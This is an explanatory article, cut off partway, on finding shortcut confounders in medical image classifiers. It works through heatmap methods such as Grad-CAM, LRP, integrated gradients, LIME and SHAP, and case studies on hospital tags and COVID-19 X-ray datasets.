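# Finding dataset confounders with heatmaps: what they show and what they miss

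## What is a dataset confounder, and when does it have a location?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", to an image. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting it until its answers match the labels people have given to thousands of images. A dataset confounder is a property of those images that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not what the classifier is supposed to detect. Text in the corner of an X-ray, the make of the scanner and the sex of the patient can all be confounders. Researchers often search for confounders with heatmaps, which mark how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction, because they could quickly see the problem if a map highlighted a hospital's tag instead of the lungs.

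### How a hospital tag becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from patients without it. Most of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, whose technicians place a small tag in the corner of each image. The tag appears on 450 of the pneumonia images and 50 of the others. A network trained on these images can get most labels right by detecting either the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves in the lungs, which are often faint, or the tag, which always looks the same. The tag is a confounder, and a decision rule that relies on it is a shortcut. The shortcut fails when the association between the tag and the label changes.

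Three possible classifiers differ in how they use the tag. The lungs-only classifier ignores it and is right on 80% of images, whether or not they show a tag or pneumonia. The tag-only classifier predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a tag. The mixed classifier uses both the lungs and the tag, and is right on 98% of the images where tag and disease agree and 50% of those where they disagree. On 1,000 new images with the same mix of tags as the training set, the tag-only classifier gets 450 positives and 450 negatives right, or 90%. If the association is reversed, so that 50 positives and 450 negatives carry the tag, the same classifier gets 50 positives and 50 negatives right, or 10%.

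| Classifier | Accuracy, same association | Accuracy, reversed association | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tag only | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Mixed | 93.2% | 54.8% | 50% |

A developer who looked only at the first column of figures would reject the lungs-only classifier, the one a new hospital would want.

Ordinary practice also produces that column. Developers usually shuffle a single collection of images and set part of it aside for testing, so anything that goes with the label in the training images also goes with it in the test images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A small network did well on new images with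 the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. No test on images from the same source can distinguish either rule from recognising the shapes.

Networks often settle on the unintended rule partly because a label doesn't show which part of the image justifies it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn, and that a network can learn a clean cue instead of a noisy one even when the noisy one is the real sign of disease. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested the point about labels directly in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. Their classifier for collapsed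 lungs, trained on yes-or-no labels, did no better than chance on their measure of robustness to spurious features, while models trained with outlines of the abnormality did far better. Most datasets lack such outlines because experts need time to draw them.

### Scores that hide the problem and scores that expose it

Medical studies usually report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of plain accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*). A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off score above which the answer becomes "pneumonia".

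AUC does not protect against confounders. The tag-only classifier, for example, gives every tagged image one score and every untagged image a lower one. With the original association, a random positive outscores a random negative with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.18, and a tie counts half, so the AUC is 0.90. When the association is reversed, the AUC falls to 0.10.

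Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran almost this experiment on real chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, left the other images alone, and tested each classifier on images with the same proportion of tags. As the tags became more common, the classifiers relied on them more and the AUC rose, coming close to 1 when every positive image had a tag.

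Worst-group accuracy can reveal reliance on a confounder that average accuracy hides. It is the classifier's lowest accuracy across groups of test images, with one group for each combination of label and confounder. The X-ray example has four groups, and the tag-only classifier gets every untagged pneumonia case wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) showed how large the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land; of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the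 blonds were men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

More recent work shows the same weakness in medical images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on X-rays of which 95% came from men with the condition or women without it. The AUC was 0.79 both on the dataset's standard test images and on a selection in which sex and effusion had no association. It fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on a selection that reversed the training pattern. When the researchers repeated the rare combinations more often during training, the three AUCs rose to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84, which shows that the images contained better evidence than the first network had used. The confounder had therefore already lowered the first two scores, though nobody could have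 told this from the 0.79 alone.

An association of 95% is extreme, and a weak confounder may do little harm. In a companion experiment with handwritten digits, where stroke thickness was the confounder, correcting for it brought no substantial gain until the association passed about 85%.

Both remedies, reversing the association and computing worst-group accuracy, require someone to already suspect the tag and know which images carry it. Heatmaps appeal to people mostly because they seem to need no such suspicion. They also reassure people. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) notes that in mammography, people take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the classifier's score is based on the cancer.

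### A note on the word "confounder"

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and it produces an association between them even though neither affects the other. Machine-learning papers often use the word for the misleading cue itself, such as the hospital tag. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the causal meaning and calling the cue a shortcut. In its formal definitions, a spurious correlation is an unwanted association in the data, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on one. The difference between a cue that is merely present in the data and one that the classifier uses is important when judging heatmaps.

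The survey also separates associations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is an accident of sampling. In either case, whether the property counts as a confounder depends on the task. Someone classifying habitats would need the background, and the bird would be the distraction. A person who knows the subject has to decide which properties are confounders, because analyzing pixels cannot settle it.

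### Three questions to ask of any confounder

A heatmap answers a question about place. How much it can help therefore depends on what sort of confounder the dataset contains.

A dataset confounder is spatial if one can point to it in the image, and non-spatial if it is spread over the whole image or thinly over many regions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) contrasts well-localised objects, such as plasters and rulers in photographs of skin, with artefacts that cannot be localised, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners.

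Confounders from the same source can differ in whether they have a location. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions that come with images, lists border, resolution, colour map and compression as marks of a particular scanner or hospital. Of these, compression has no location, although a border does. The same attribute can also be localised in one kind of image and spread out in another. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) expect the signs of gender in a photograph of a face to be in particular places, while in a chest X-ray the signs of sex may come partly from the shadow of breast tissue, which extends across much of the image. They warn that this is how people would explain it, and that a model may use something else.

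A confounder that has a location can lie outside the region the task needs or inside it. A tag in the corner of the image covers no lung, so a bright spot there on the heatmap is plainly suspicious. A chest drain, a tube doctors insert to let air or fluid out from around a lung, runs through the area where a classifier has to look for a collapsed lung. It is called an overlapping confounder because its location is also a legitimate place to look. Pahde and colleagues point out that masking such an artefact may remove information the classifier needs.

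The overlap can involve visual features as well as position. In photographs of skin, the colours that indicate a dangerous mole can be hard to separate from natural variation in skin tone. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, gives the example of glaucoma and ageing, which both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. A classifier that detects glaucoma and one that only detects old age could therefore both use the same small patch of the image.

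A person may not recognise a confounder even when shown where it is. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. All three cues had a known location in the image, but the researchers classed the blur as non-visible because people don't see a slightly soft background as an object or a mark. A heatmap could highlight exactly the right pixels, and a viewer might still conclude that the classifier was using the background in some general way, or that the map was noisy.

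A confounder can be non-spatial or invisible without being both. An X-ray that is much too bright looks wrong to anyone, but the brightness has no specific location in the image. Race in medical images seems to be both non-spatial and invisible. Its signs appear to be spread out, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) observes that clinicians cannot read race from the image even though computers can.

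| Confounder | Does it have a location? | Outside or inside the region the task needs? | Can a person recognise it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tag | Yes | Outside | Yes |
| Chest drain, when the task is to find a collapsed lung | Yes | Inside | Yes |
| Background blur | Yes | Outside | Barely |
| Overall brightness | No | Both | Only if the shift is large |
| Scanner noise | No | Both | Rarely |
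| Sex, in a chest X-ray | Partly | Both | Partly |
| Race, in a chest X-ray | Mostly not | Both | No |

These entries are typical cases and can change with the task. A chest drain lies outside the relevant region if the classifier is trained to detect a broken collarbone. Brightness becomes a spatial confounder if someone has enhanced only the part of the image around a lesion.

### Encoding and reliance

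A model encodes an attribute, such as the patient's age, if one can read that attribute from the model's internal features, but it relies on the attribute only if its predictions depend on it.

The distinction between encoding an attribute and using it matters because encoding is easy to measure and easy to mistake for proof of use. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) compared chest X-ray models that encoded age about equally well. Another network could predict a patient's age from each model's features with an average error of roughly nine years. When the training data had no association between age and disease, the models' performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age. When the researchers built in a strong association, it differed by 47% per decade. Achara and colleagues have since found the same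 pattern with sex, which was about as easy to predict from a model trained on balanced data as from one trained on heavily biased data.

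## How is a heatmap computed?

A heatmap is meant to measure what a model relies on, not what it encodes. The method divides responsibility for the model's output on one image among the image's pixels or regions, and each one's share is called its attribution. Methods define responsibility differently, so two of them can give quite different maps for the same model and X-ray.

A classifier first computes a score for each class, such as pneumonia, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Many methods explain the score, written S below, rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score because the probability of one class can go up when only the scores of the others go down.

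### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if a single pixel became very slightly brighter. Simonyan and his co-authors started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

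attribution of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value. A colour pixel has three values, which give three results, and the researchers kept the largest. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one pass.

The output has one number per pixel, which is fine enough to trace the outline of a hospital tag. Unfortunately it often looks like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph so little that nobody could see the difference, and found that the derivatives for a pixel still swung sharply. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and average the maps:

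SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × the sum of the gradient maps of the n noisy copies

Noise of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values worked best on photographs, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The researchers judged this by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, darker than black or brighter than white, which adds new noise to the map. A pure white tag on a black background is the worst case, since about half of its pixel values leave the range in every copy.

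Averaging over small disturbances doesn't solve saturation, which is a more serious problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Once a classifier has strong evidence of a tag, its output may level off in the same way. Dimming the tag slightly then wouldn't change the output, so the gradient map leaves the tag dark even though removing it would change the diagnosis.

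### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors designed integrated gradients to avoid the plateau. The method takes a second input, a baseline image b that stands for the absence of any content and is usually black. It moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x

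F is the model's output. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the output. For real networks, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

The attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b), a property known as completeness, so they can be read as shares of the change in output. For example, if the output rises from 0.02 for the black image to 0.92 for the X-ray, and the attributions of the tag's pixels add up to 0.60, the tag accounts for two thirds of the rise.

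A pixel with the same value as the baseline has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, so its attribution is exactly zero, however the model uses it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which would never be highlighted with a black baseline. A black box that hides a patient's name would be missed for the same reason. A white baseline would reveal the box but miss a white tag.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

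Most image classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, which apply small pattern detectors in successive layers. The last layer of detectors outputs feature maps, also called channels. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that add up each feature map over all positions, multiply each total by a weight for the class, and sum the results to get S. Nothing prevents one from multiplying first and adding up the positions later. This gives the class activation map, or CAM:

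CAM at position (i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ is feature map k and wₖ is its weight. The heatmap's cells add up to the class score if the constant term is set to zero. CAM works only on networks with this ending.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, removes the restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The weight of a channel is the average, over all positions, of the derivative of the score with respect to that channel:

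αₖ = average over (i, j) of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM at (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Taking the maximum with zero, called rectification, discards every cell whose weighted sum is negative, on the grounds that such cells probably belong to other classes.

Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to do the calculation by hand.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient for map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient for map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
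|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | **2** | | **−1** | | |

The channel weights are 2 and −1, so the top right cell gets 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. The top left cell gets −3, which is evidence against the class, but the heatmap shows it as zero.

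Averaging the gradients also discards information about where they were large. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) note in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* that this sometimes puts the highlight in the wrong place, and that a variant called HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient. With HiResCAM, the bottom left cell in the table would get 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, so a region that Grad-CAM leaves dark would light up.

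Grad-CAM is attractive for finding confounders because its maps are specific to a class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that it highlighted the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog". Guided backpropagation, a pixel-level relative of the input gradient, gave nearly the same map for both classes. If a tag is highlighted for "pneumonia" but not for "healthy", we know that the model treats it as evidence for pneumonia.

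### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the whole output at the last neuron. Each neuron divides what it has among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until everything reaches the pixels. If input i contributed zᵢⱼ to neuron j, the contributions sum to zⱼ, and neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, then

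share for input i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Apart from constant terms in the network, the total stays the same from layer to layer. The trouble is that zⱼ can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, and the shares then explode. The epsilon rule makes the divisor larger:

share for input i = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ, with −ε in place of +ε if zⱼ is negative

The alpha-beta rule keeps positive and negative contributions apart, with α + β = 1:

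share for input i = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. For example, a neuron might have relevance 2 and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2.

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

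The epsilon rule lost half of the relevance, and the alpha-beta rule, with these settings, removed the evidence against the class. People also combine the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses the epsilon rule for the final layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

LRP is useful for finding confounders because it can keep the sign of each pixel's contribution, so a heatmap can show evidence against a disease as well as evidence for it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is built internally. They construct two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions. Two classifiers could therefore rely on a tag to the same extent and have different maps.

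### Covering parts of the image: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods need no access to the network's interior. They edit the image and record what happens to the output.

Occlusion covers one patch at a time:

attribution of a patch = S(image) − S(image with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped steeply and the top prediction became "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. The method directly measures the effect of hiding something, which is close to what one wants to know about a tag. But the probability may fall just because the training images contained no such grey squares.

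LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random selections of them, run the classifier on each edited image, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of visible patches. The fit chooses the weights w that minimise

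Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · z)²

where z is a list of ones and zeros for visible and grey patches, f(z) is the classifier's output, and π(z) counts an edited image more heavily the closer it is to the original. The weights are the attributions, and every pixel in a patch gets the same one. By default LIME's software uses 50 patches and 1,000 edited images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

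LIME can only highlight a confounder cleanly if some patch matches it. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier of scanned documents from a dataset with a known confounder, the identification codes printed on the pages. Standard superpixels cut across lines of text and often obscured the classifier's use of the codes. When the researchers instead used text boxes from a text-recognition program as patches, the codes stood out. Repeated runs on the same page were also more consistent with text boxes, with a rank correlation of 0.93, against 0.79 and 0.43 for two common superpixel methods. A plain 4-by-4 grid was even more repeatable, at 0.98, but did worse than text boxes on tests of whether the highlighted regions affected the classifier's output.

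SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule for sharing costs from economics. It reveals the patches one by one, notes how much the output changes when each appears, and averages over the possible orders:

attribution of a patch = average over all orders of (output just after the patch appears − output just before)

Suppose an X-ray has two patches, the tag and the lungs. The classifier's output is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the tag visible, 0.5 with only the lungs visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The tag adds 0.6 if it appears first and 0.4 if it appears second, so its score is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the lungs 0.3. Occlusion would give the tag 0.4 and the lungs 0.2.

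Occlusion and SHAP differ more when cues are redundant. If either patch alone were enough for an output of 0.9, hiding one would not change the output, so occlusion would give both patches a score of zero, while SHAP would give each 0.4. This matters because a confounder often appears alongside real signs of disease.

SHAP takes a lot of computation, since even 50 patches can be added in far too many orders to try them all, so the software has to sample them. Its way of dividing credit is also debatable. When the output is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3, the Shapley rule splits the credit evenly, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all of it to the smaller input. Sundararajan and his co-authors, who proposed integrated gradients, acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

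### Resolution

| Method | Smallest unit with its own number | Runs of the network per map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Pixel | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | About 50 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | 20–300 |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of the last feature map | 1 |
| LRP | Pixel | 1 |
| Occlusion | Patch | One per patch |
| LIME | Superpixel | About 1,000 |
| SHAP | Superpixel | One per superpixel, for each order sampled |

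Grad-CAM is quick and class-specific, but its heatmaps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last feature map for a 224-by-224-pixel input is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray was downsized from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, each cell covers 320 by 320 pixels of the original.

A tag of 20 by 10 pixels fills about a fifth of such a cell. To display the map, software enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends each cell into its neighbours. A single active cell becomes a soft blob 64 pixels wide that peaks at the centre of the cell, wherever in the cell the tag lies. If the tag is near the shoulder, the blob may also cover part of the lung, and a radiologist could reasonably mistake it for a finding. Each cell's value also depends on pixels outside its own square, because every layer pools information from the surrounding area.

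A finer grid helps heatmaps locate objects more accurately. Zhou and colleagues modified the GoogLeNet network so that its last feature map had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The error in locating objects with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the error in naming them with one guess rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer also gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps distinguish much less well between classes.

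### Choices that change the picture

Between the computed numbers and the coloured picture, someone makes several more decisions, and papers don't always report them.

One choice in computing a heatmap is the target class. A map can explain the class the model predicted, the correct class, or the difference between two classes, as Samek and Müller (2019) point out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Many yes-or-no classifiers have a single output, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the usual CAM methods then highlight only evidence for "yes". If "yes" means disease and a tag marks the healthy patients' X-rays, the map won't highlight the tag. Zhang and colleagues instead take the gradient of the output's absolute value, so the map explains whichever answer the model gave. When they applied this method to a classifier of facial attributes, many maps for the more common answer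 were blank or lit up only in the corners of the image. They concluded that the model was giving that answer by default, using a built-in constant and hardly any evidence from the face.

Another choice is whether to show signed gradients or their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer heatmaps for everyday photographs with absolute values, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. They recommend keeping the sign for white digits on black, where its meaning is constant. With absolute values, a tag that pushes the model towards pneumonia looks the same as one that pushes it away.

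Scaling probably misleads people most. Software commonly divides each map by its own largest value so that the colours fill the whole range. The Grad-CAM map worked out above, with values 0, 7, 0 and 3, becomes 0, 1, 0 and 0.43. A second image's map, with values 0, 0.07, 0 and 0.03, becomes the same, so the two pictures are identical even though the first map's original values are a hundred times larger. Using one scale for all images, or printing the maximum beside each map, would keep the difference visible.

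A few extreme pixels can also make the rest of a map look black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the top colour. A 200-pixel tag would look no brighter than the other 300 pixels, even if its attributions were far higher.

Smoothing and thresholds have similar effects. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) blurred their gradient maps slightly and displayed only values above the median. This threshold highlights half of the image no matter how weak the attributions are. Samek and Müller accept such processing for ordinary users but argue that developers need the full-resolution map, including the negative evidence.

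### A number for each place

Whatever the choices, a heatmap gives a number for each location, but the number does not identify which property of that location mattered. Suppose a map highlights the corner with the hospital tag, and separate tests have established that the map faithfully reflects the trained model. The classifier might be using the letters, the tag's brightness, its sharp edges, or the fact that the tag covers something else. Four classifiers, each using one of these, could all produce the same map, yet they would behave differently at a hospital that prints other letters in the same white ink.

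A detailed heatmap can narrow down what a network might be using. When Sundararajan and his co-authors applied integrated gradients to photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They inferred that the network was focusing on the boundary, but this was still their interpretation of where the attributions fell. Some cues have no such spatial pattern to interpret. Ribeiro and his co-authors concede that if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of superpixels can explain the prediction.

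## Which confounders have heatmaps exposed?

Most of the confounders that researchers have found with heatmaps are in a specific part of the image, unlike a sepia tone, which covers all of it. Examples include a line of text, a metal token and a streak of ink. The evidence that a model relied on them varies in strength. In some cases the researchers changed the cue and the prediction changed too, while in others the heatmap mostly illustrated something they already knew.

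### Horses, aeroplanes and wolves

The best-known confounder exposed by heatmaps is a text tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image recognition benchmark of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both were trained on this dataset and scored well on horses. The network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed because people rarely look through so many photographs.

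The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Other researchers have since challenged this account. The tag cannot fully explain the classifier's "horse" answers, because four fifths of the horse images don't have the tag. The classifier also used wooden hurdles and other things that appear around riders.

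The neural network also learned to treat plain blue padding at the edges of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepts only square images, so software pads the others, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed strongly. They had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps.

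The other famous example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME's heatmaps would help people notice the flaw. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

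Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the heatmaps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but nearly half the students had already suspected the snow from the photographs alone, and there was no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without heatmaps.

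### Hospital tokens and pneumonia

The hospital tag in the opening example has a real counterpart. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

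Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images. This worked because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the source doesn't help, the trained network reached an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

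Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Class activation maps of 7 by 7 cells showed especially strong evidence in the corners, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. These heatmaps explain the network that identified hospitals, so they show that the token was available as a cue and easy to learn. They don't prove that a pneumonia detector relied on it, although they are often taken as proof of that.

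The token was also only one of many cues. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. For the heatmaps of individual X-rays, the researchers subtracted the average across cells, because otherwise the token would not have stood out. Someone who saw only those heatmaps would conclude that covering the token solves the problem. It is unclear why the hospital could also be identified from other cells, though the researchers suggest differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

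Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia detectors exploit which hospital an X-ray came from. They changed the training data instead of the images, building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems. All five sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia but differed in how many of the cases came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospital systems | AUC, Indiana |
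|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals. On images from Indiana, every unbalanced set gave a lower AUC than the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is too large to be chance in all four unbalanced sets. The experiment shows that the network relied on cues to the hospital overall, but not how much it relied on the token in particular.

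The researchers found one of the cues without a heatmap. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. When the researchers looked through the images themselves, they found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

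### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The most thorough investigation of this kind is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources, however trivial, coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this arrangement in Dataset I and built Dataset II from more similar sources.

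| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images of 262 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites (GitHub-COVID) | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at one American hospital (ChestX-ray14) |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients at several hospitals around Valencia, Spain (BIMCV-COVID-19+) | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia (PadChest) |

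They trained the same type of network as Zech and colleagues. A network trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of its performance on Dataset II. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I. The researchers hadn't expected this, because one team had published both halves of Dataset II, with data from one region. However, the halves came from different periods and a different range of hospitals.

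A drop like this can have causes other than a confounder, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. A large network might be more prone to learn accidental details, so they also tested two simpler models, which showed the same gap. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. The images from publications were likely to show obvious disease, while the Spanish patients counted as positive on the basis of a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked clear. The gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

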